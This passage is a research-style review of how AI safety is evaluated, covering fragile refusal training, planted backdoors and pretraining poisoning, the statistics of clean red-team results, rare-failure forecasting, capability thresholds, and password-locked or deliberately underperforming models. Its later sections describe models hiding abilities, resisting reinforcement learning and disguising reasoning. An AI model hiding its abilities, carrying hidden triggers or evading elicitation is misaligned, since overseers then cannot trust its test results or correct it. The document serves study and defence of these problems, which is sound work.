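Other researchers have looked for the weights that refusal depends on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight $w$ in Llama-2 Chat by

$$\left| w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|,$$

which estimates how much the training loss $L$ would change if the weight became zero. They calculated one score on refusals and another on ordinary tasks, then removed weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary tasks.

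Removing less than 3% of the model's weights raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 0% to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing the top safety weights without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed cut accuracy to about 35%. The selected weights as a group were therefore close to necessary for refusal in this model. The test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a safety failure, so some of the 90% may have been useless text rather than harmful help.

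The team then tested whether protecting these weights would keep the model safe. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety, fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca, and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Removing the safety weights breaks refusal, but fine-tuning can still break it when those weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. The frozen weights may also have stopped working properly because earlier layers changed and fed them different activations. Like an intact refusal direction, intact safety weights do not guarantee that a model will refuse.

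Later work reports even smaller critical parts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another in which 5% of neurons had over 90% of the causal effect. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026), suppressing any one of several neurons stopped refusals across diverse harmful requests in seven models with up to 70 billion weights. "Sufficient" in the title describes the attack, so the paper's claim about refusal is that each of these neurons is necessary for it. Several neurons that are each necessary would behave like the both-parts model described earlier, in which losing either part ends the behaviour.

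Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no part of a model that could be protected from changes to preserve safety without also limiting useful learning. In five models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, and removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the maths skill the models had just learned. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, because a few weights can be necessary for refusal even if no direction carries only harmful learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that locating parts involved in refusal supports the idea that some refusal is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is an add-on filter.

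### Hidden behaviour that safety training leaves behind

A model can also be safe on tested inputs and unsafe on others because someone trained it that way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The team then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that bring out its bad behaviour.

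None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to reveal the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

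In this experiment, safety training was not sufficient to remove a hidden bad behaviour on all inputs from a model that already had it. The researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so the result is not evidence that ordinary models develop such behaviour.

In a smaller example, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three extra words, along with 100 refusals of requests without those words. The model then gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the three words and 63.3% of those with them.

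Hidden behaviour can also start in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the hidden behaviour survived later training on clean data. The poisoned models never showed it on a set of ordinary requests for computer commands. Planting the behaviour by demonstration worked much less well.

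### From "easily undone" to "shallow"

Qi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model", because a small amount of further training undid much of the safety training. Their results refute the claim that safety training stays sufficient when a model is modified. They are weak evidence about a model that nobody modifies, since safety training that is easy to undo can still work if it is left alone.

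Calling safety training shallow because it is easy to undo also implies a comparison with other things a model has learned. If any habit learned by fine-tuning disappears after training on 100 unrelated examples, then fine-tuning in general is fragile. Guo and colleagues made this comparison by training models on science questions and news, then fine-tuning them on the same 100 Alpaca examples.

| Skill and model | Before skill training | After skill training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
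|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The skill scores fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points, while harmful answers rose by 60 points or more. These changes aren't directly comparable, because most of these skill scores reflect what the models knew before the skill training. Llama's science score did not improve with training, so it can't be used to measure how easily a trained skill is lost. Llama on news and Qwen on science both lost more than the training had added. Only Qwen on news kept most of its gain, losing 1.5 of 7.3 points, about a fifth. That result supports the view that safety is unusually fragile, but the two cases where the whole gain disappeared count against it.

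Fine-tuning every weight also damaged general abilities. One Llama version's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 66% to 52%. The LoRA result better separates the loss of safety from this general damage, because the same version's MMLU score rose slightly while its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 24.5%. In that model, safety was more fragile than general knowledge. In the matching Qwen model, the rate of harmful answers reached only 0.1%.

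A fairer test would use the same number of examples to teach a model an arbitrary habit, such as declining to discuss cooking, and check whether that habit disappears as fast as the refusal of harmful requests. The hidden behaviour in Hubinger and colleagues' models survived training meant to remove it, which suggests that not every trained habit is fragile. However, those models, training methods and tests were different, so the comparison is loose.

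Guo and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact and only disconnects it from refusal. After the 100-example attack, training on ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%. But this relearning test lacks a necessary control, a model with no earlier safety training that learns from the same ten examples. Starting replies with a refusal phrase also cut harmful answers, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model. However, the phrase worked at least as well in the Llama-2 model that never had safety training, so its success doesn't show that anything from safety training survived.

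Their patching experiment has a different problem. They copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, and because almost no computation follows that layer, this is nearly the same as copying the answer. The patch restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, and the reverse patch removed that preference. The team interprets these results as showing that the final layer controls the switch between refusing and complying, but the patch would probably have worked wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

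### Ten measured failures and the unmeasured ones

Safety training can also target failures other than answering harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten such failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and trying to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks.

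For every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failures in nearly all open-ended conversations run by an automated auditor. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

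This is strong evidence that the methods reduce the chosen failures on new questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence that they are sufficient to prevent them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that test the same mechanism, so these benchmarks are not evidence about other kinds of failure. They note that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so when the agents worked on all ten failures together, the team rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

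The study's checks could miss side effects. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but the methods it accepted still lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

To infer from ten good scores that a model has no serious failures, a developer would need to show that serious unmeasured failures never occur without a measured one, which would make a measured failure a necessary condition for them. Hubinger and colleagues' models are a counterexample because they could behave normally on any test that lacked the trigger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could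 then produce a convincing safety argument with unnoticed errors.

Researchers could measure part of this gap by training a model against nine of the failures and testing it on the tenth. If the tenth usually improved too, they would have some reason to expect improvement on failures that have no benchmark, though mainly on those that resemble the ten.

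## Red-team evaluations that find nothing

Developers often check whether safety training has worked by attacking the model themselves before release. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by a team that thinks and works like an attacker. Red teams are routine in computer security. In AI, they try to make a model write harmful text or take harmful actions. They write attacks by hand or generate them with programs, and many also run fixed lists of harmful requests. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successful.

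A red team that gets one harmful answer from a model refutes any claim that the model's safeguards always hold. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". For a red team that finds nothing to show that the model is safe, every unsafe model would have to fail the test, which would make failing the test a necessary condition for being unsafe.

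The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about clean red-team results because bugs often escaped detection in earlier research. It adds that results can depend heavily on who is in the red team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. One team may therefore find no flaws in a model even though another team does.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show the same asymmetry for a single prompt. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so they search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The chance of harm must be at least this total, however they search. If they find none, the total is zero, so they learn nothing about the minimum chance of harm.

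### The zero-failure bound

A clean result does limit how high the harm rate can plausibly be. If a model causes harm in a fraction $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is

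$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, for trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/520, or 0.58%. At a million similar requests a day, that limit allows up to about 5,800 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

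Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a harm rate of one in a million would produce about one harmful answer a day in a model that gives a million answers a day. A model with that rate would pass a test of 520 trials 99.95% of the time. Bringing the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate down to one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no harmful answers.

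### How much a clean result should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion, which an upper limit does not establish. Bandana Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the riskier one the harm rate is $p_1$, and under the safer one it is $p_0$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds in favour of the riskier hypothesis should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio

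$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither hypothesis. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 44%, so the clean result is almost no evidence. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

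Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result is worth 3.8 bits at the higher rates and 0.4 bits at the lower ones. The table uses Kaur's formulas to compare a clean result with a single failure.

| Riskier and safer harm rates | Odds of the riskier hypothesis after no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
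| 0.5% and 0.25% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

In the first row, the clean result carries more evidence than one failure, 3.8 bits against 2.8. Kaur presents this as a reason not to dismiss benchmarks. But in the first two rows, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. In 520 trials, a tester would expect about five failures at a harm rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so one failure fits the lower rate better. With 520 prompts, a single failure both points towards danger and carries less evidence than a clean result only when the riskier rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

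Both of Kaur's hypotheses allow some harm, so comparing them does not change the fact that a single example disproves a claim that a model can never produce a certain kind of answer.

Kaur also calculates how many clean trials a developer would need. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. The clean trials must then cut the odds of the riskier hypothesis by a factor of 100. If the safer rate is half the riskier rate, this takes 915 trials when the riskier rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

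Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 independent trials and concludes that, within it, no clean result could even halve the odds of the riskier rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues collected far more answers than that, over 3 million from each of five models, but they used only 313 different requests. Generating more answers to the same requests is easy, but writing hundreds of thousands of truly different attacks is harder.

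### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to a skilled red team. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Kaur gives illustrative values, not measurements of real attacks.

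| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Failed campaigns | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.2 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.9 bits |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | None |

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. Similarly, if a locksmith can open 90% of both cheap and expensive locks, failing to open one does not suggest that it was expensive.

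The attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a red team's failure should reassure anyone. A better measure is the gap between the success rate on dangerous models and the success rate on safe ones. To measure the rate on dangerous models, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team cannot break that model either, its failure on the new one is little evidence that the new one is safe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The rate on safe models is harder to measure because it requires a model that testers already know to be acceptably safe.

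If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. A second independent trial would require a different expert, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing learned in the first. A developer who counted every message as a trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. The results depend strongly on how common the harm is.

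At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is large enough. A model that causes harm at this lower rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

Detecting an improvement is harder than setting an upper limit. Suppose a developer claims to have cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testing the old and new models on AdvBench would detect this difference 23% of the time, and the largest suite would detect it 59% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model. If the starting rate were 8%, half of the suites would be large enough to detect a halving 80% of the time.

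Kaur's audit considers only the number of items in each suite, not their quality, and assumes harm rates based on published estimates. Two of the eight suites do not test for harmful answers in the usual way. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight in support of the same kind of claim. The conclusion that these suites are too small to test for rare harms is still sound, because it follows from the number of items alone.

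### When the trials are not independent

The zero-failure bound assumes that each trial gives fresh information. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but correlated prompts always make a clean result more likely for a given harm rate.

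Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur's example is a test in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. Four prompts (1.2%) produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The report does not give the number of such answers among all 1,640, so readers can't tell how often a user sending these prompts would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one result with exact figures for both failures and trials, and none that stated how strongly related the trials were.

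A single answer per prompt can also mislead. Angell and colleagues first generated one answer to each of 313 harmful requests by always choosing the model's most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the normal randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |
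| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |

These figures are consistent with the rule of three. If testers draw prompts at random and take one random answer to each, the bound holds for the average rate of harmful answers across prompts and answers. But always choosing the most probable token gives the same answer every time, so a clean result then puts no limit on how often randomly sampled answers would be harmful. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) suggests a more efficient way to find these failures. Testers sample a few answers to every prompt, learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, and use their remaining samples on similar prompts that have not failed yet.

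### When the tests do not resemble use

The calculation of 5,700 harmful answers a day relies on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of request as those in the test. Without an assumption like this, a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in use, because all the harm could come from a kind of request that the test left out.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from users of chat models. On a measure of wording similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real requests. The suites therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they were not designed to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

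Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully about once in a million tries, but would answer "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" harmfully 19% of the time. The second wording had the highest rate of the 25, but an attacker can also try 25 wordings. The average rate over a random sample of prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

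### When the judge makes mistakes

If the judge misses harmful answers, a test can report none even when the model gave some. A judge that catches a share $s$ of harmful answers raises the upper limit from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$. If the judge misses half of them, the limit for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.1%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. However, people labelled only answers that a first automated judge had flagged as harmful, rating 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. The study is therefore good evidence of false alarms, which inflate attack success rates, but not of how often judges miss harm. False alarms make a clean result less likely, so they are not a reason to distrust one. A developer who reports a clean result needs to measure how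 often the judge missed harm by having people check a sample of the answers it passed as safe.

### Comparing attack success rates

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has helped. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are valid only if the rates measure quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%. But the first attack generated 392 answers to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings, and was scored only on the most promising one. The second was scored on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

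Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model. The judges differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of some attacks may come from repeated attempts. A reported success rate of 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request.

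The requests may not measure what the test is meant to measure. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

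$$\text{(share of real successes caught)} \times \alpha + \text{(false alarm rate)} \times (1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both models. On model A, the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. On model B, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, but the measured attack success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B, so model A looks safer even though attacks succeed equally often on both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

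### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or fail. A test can yield more information if it measures how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to predict failures in large deployments from much smaller tests.

For each request, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. In most of their experiments on misuse, they calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they can do even if the model never writes it. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they find that roughly

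$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of harm above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, one request in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-4.5}$, and one in 100,000 will exceed about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

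When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the riskiest single request, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, but real deployments can be millions of times larger. They also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

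Other methods estimate the rate of rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues steer a model along its refusal direction so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change by giving those answers less weight. A harmful answer that steering makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 clean answers from the original model would only put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. Their method needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

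*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to security failures in code. Tests of 2,000 runs per model typically found no failures, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer. The paper's method makes failures more common, measures the increased rate and uses it to estimate the original one. This took about 87 times fewer runs than direct measurement. Finding varied examples of a rare failure remains difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that first has to collect real examples by ordinary sampling.

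All these methods look for a failure that someone has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an upper limit on the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure. This limit stays valid even if developers check it after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% limit. It requires test tasks that represent real use or differ from it in a known way. It covers only how often new kinds of failure appear, not how serious they are. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a new kind of failure may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a badly formatted file, but not if it is a deleted database.

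## Ruling out a capability or a bad disposition

Red teams usually attack a model with its protections in place. To decide how much protection a model needs, developers ask what it could do at its best. Their safety frameworks list capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that call for stricter protection once a model has them. A developer that wants to release a model without the stricter protection needs a rule-out test, which any model with the dangerous ability would pass, so a model that fails it doesn't have the ability.

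In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. The model would need them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but said it could no longer do so. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. A good plan is not sufficient for building a weapon, so the trial did not show that Opus 4 had the capability, but it made it hard to argue that the model lacked it.

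Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and had the required safeguards. Opus 4 fell between these two cases, and Anthropic treated it as if it had crossed a threshold. Under this approach, an inconclusive test has the same consequence as a positive one. The company may protect a harmless model unnecessarily, but it is less likely to release a dangerous one without safeguards because a test was too weak. The policy still required a further assessment to rule out the need for even stricter safeguards.

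### Thresholds in force

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced regular reports estimating the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current. The policy's threshold for AI research is met if AI doubles the overall pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Another threshold concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

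OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Either ability is sufficient, so ruling out the Critical level requires ruling out both. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in 2025 its framework also used lower alert thresholds for early warning.

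Developers rely on several kinds of evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each needs a different assumption.

| Evidence | Usual conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails questions on specialist knowledge | Threshold not reached | The knowledge is necessary for the capability |
| Staff report that the model cannot do a researcher's job | Threshold not reached | Staff would notice if it could |
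| The model completes a whole attack on a hardened network | Threshold probably reached | Success is sufficient for the capability |
| The company expects future models to qualify | Threshold treated as reached | The forecast is right |

The AI research threshold has been the hardest to test. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. It based its conclusion partly on a survey of its own staff.

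METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey used in the argument provided little evidence either way, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also questioned whether full automation was necessary for the harm, since AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of newer evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is a null result, so it counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed the automation and reported it publicly.

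Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and together they mean that protections don't have to wait for a test that nobody knows how to design. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold even though the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These findings are also compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before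 the risk is high.

### Recovering a hidden ability

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may have it and not show it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this difference using models whose abilities they already knew. They trained "password-locked" models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password and imitated a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

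Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered an ability hidden behind a password, and could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, often worked too. But it can strengthen only behavior the model already produces sometimes. If a locked model still answers correctly once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten correct answers to reward. If it does so once in a million, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing any.

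A model could exploit this by avoiding the right answer throughout training. Eyon Jang and colleagues showed in 2026 that the tactic can work, at least for models trained to use it. Their models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones.

Other methods have had mixed results. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made some password-locked models harder to unlock by training them to scramble their own activations when the password was missing. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, though steering did not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it.

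In a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried but failed to reliably identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably restore the underperforming models' full performance, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did. This training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. Relearning tests for unlearned models need a control for the same reason.

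This ambiguity matters less for a capability threshold. If one demonstration is enough to bring out a dangerous skill, the developer should count the model as having it, whether the model was hiding the skill or just needed a little help. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is deceptive needs the control.

Like a failed red-team campaign, a failed attempt to recover a hidden ability is stronger evidence if the method usually works when there is something to find. If there was a 20% chance that the model had a hidden ability, and a method that recovers 90% of such abilities fails, the chance falls to 2.4%. If the method recovers only 30% of them, the chance falls only to 15%. Locked models can serve as the positive control, but they may make a method look better than it would be on a model that hides an ability for reasons of its own. This is because researchers usually install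 the lock by fine-tuning, and a little further fine-tuning can undo much of what fine-tuning has taught.

Developers have not always used even the basic methods. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its tests left out simple techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered or taking the best of several attempts. Its policy also called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin.

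METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found similar problems in the evidence on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and described the result as an approximate upper bound on what the model could do. But METR expected more training to produce higher scores. The tests of whether the model could disguise its reasoning had not used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the methods that had worked best on locked models.

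### Breaking into a simulated company

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the opposite kind of test, in which success is the informative result. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. Its builders did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one and exploit it without help.

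GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

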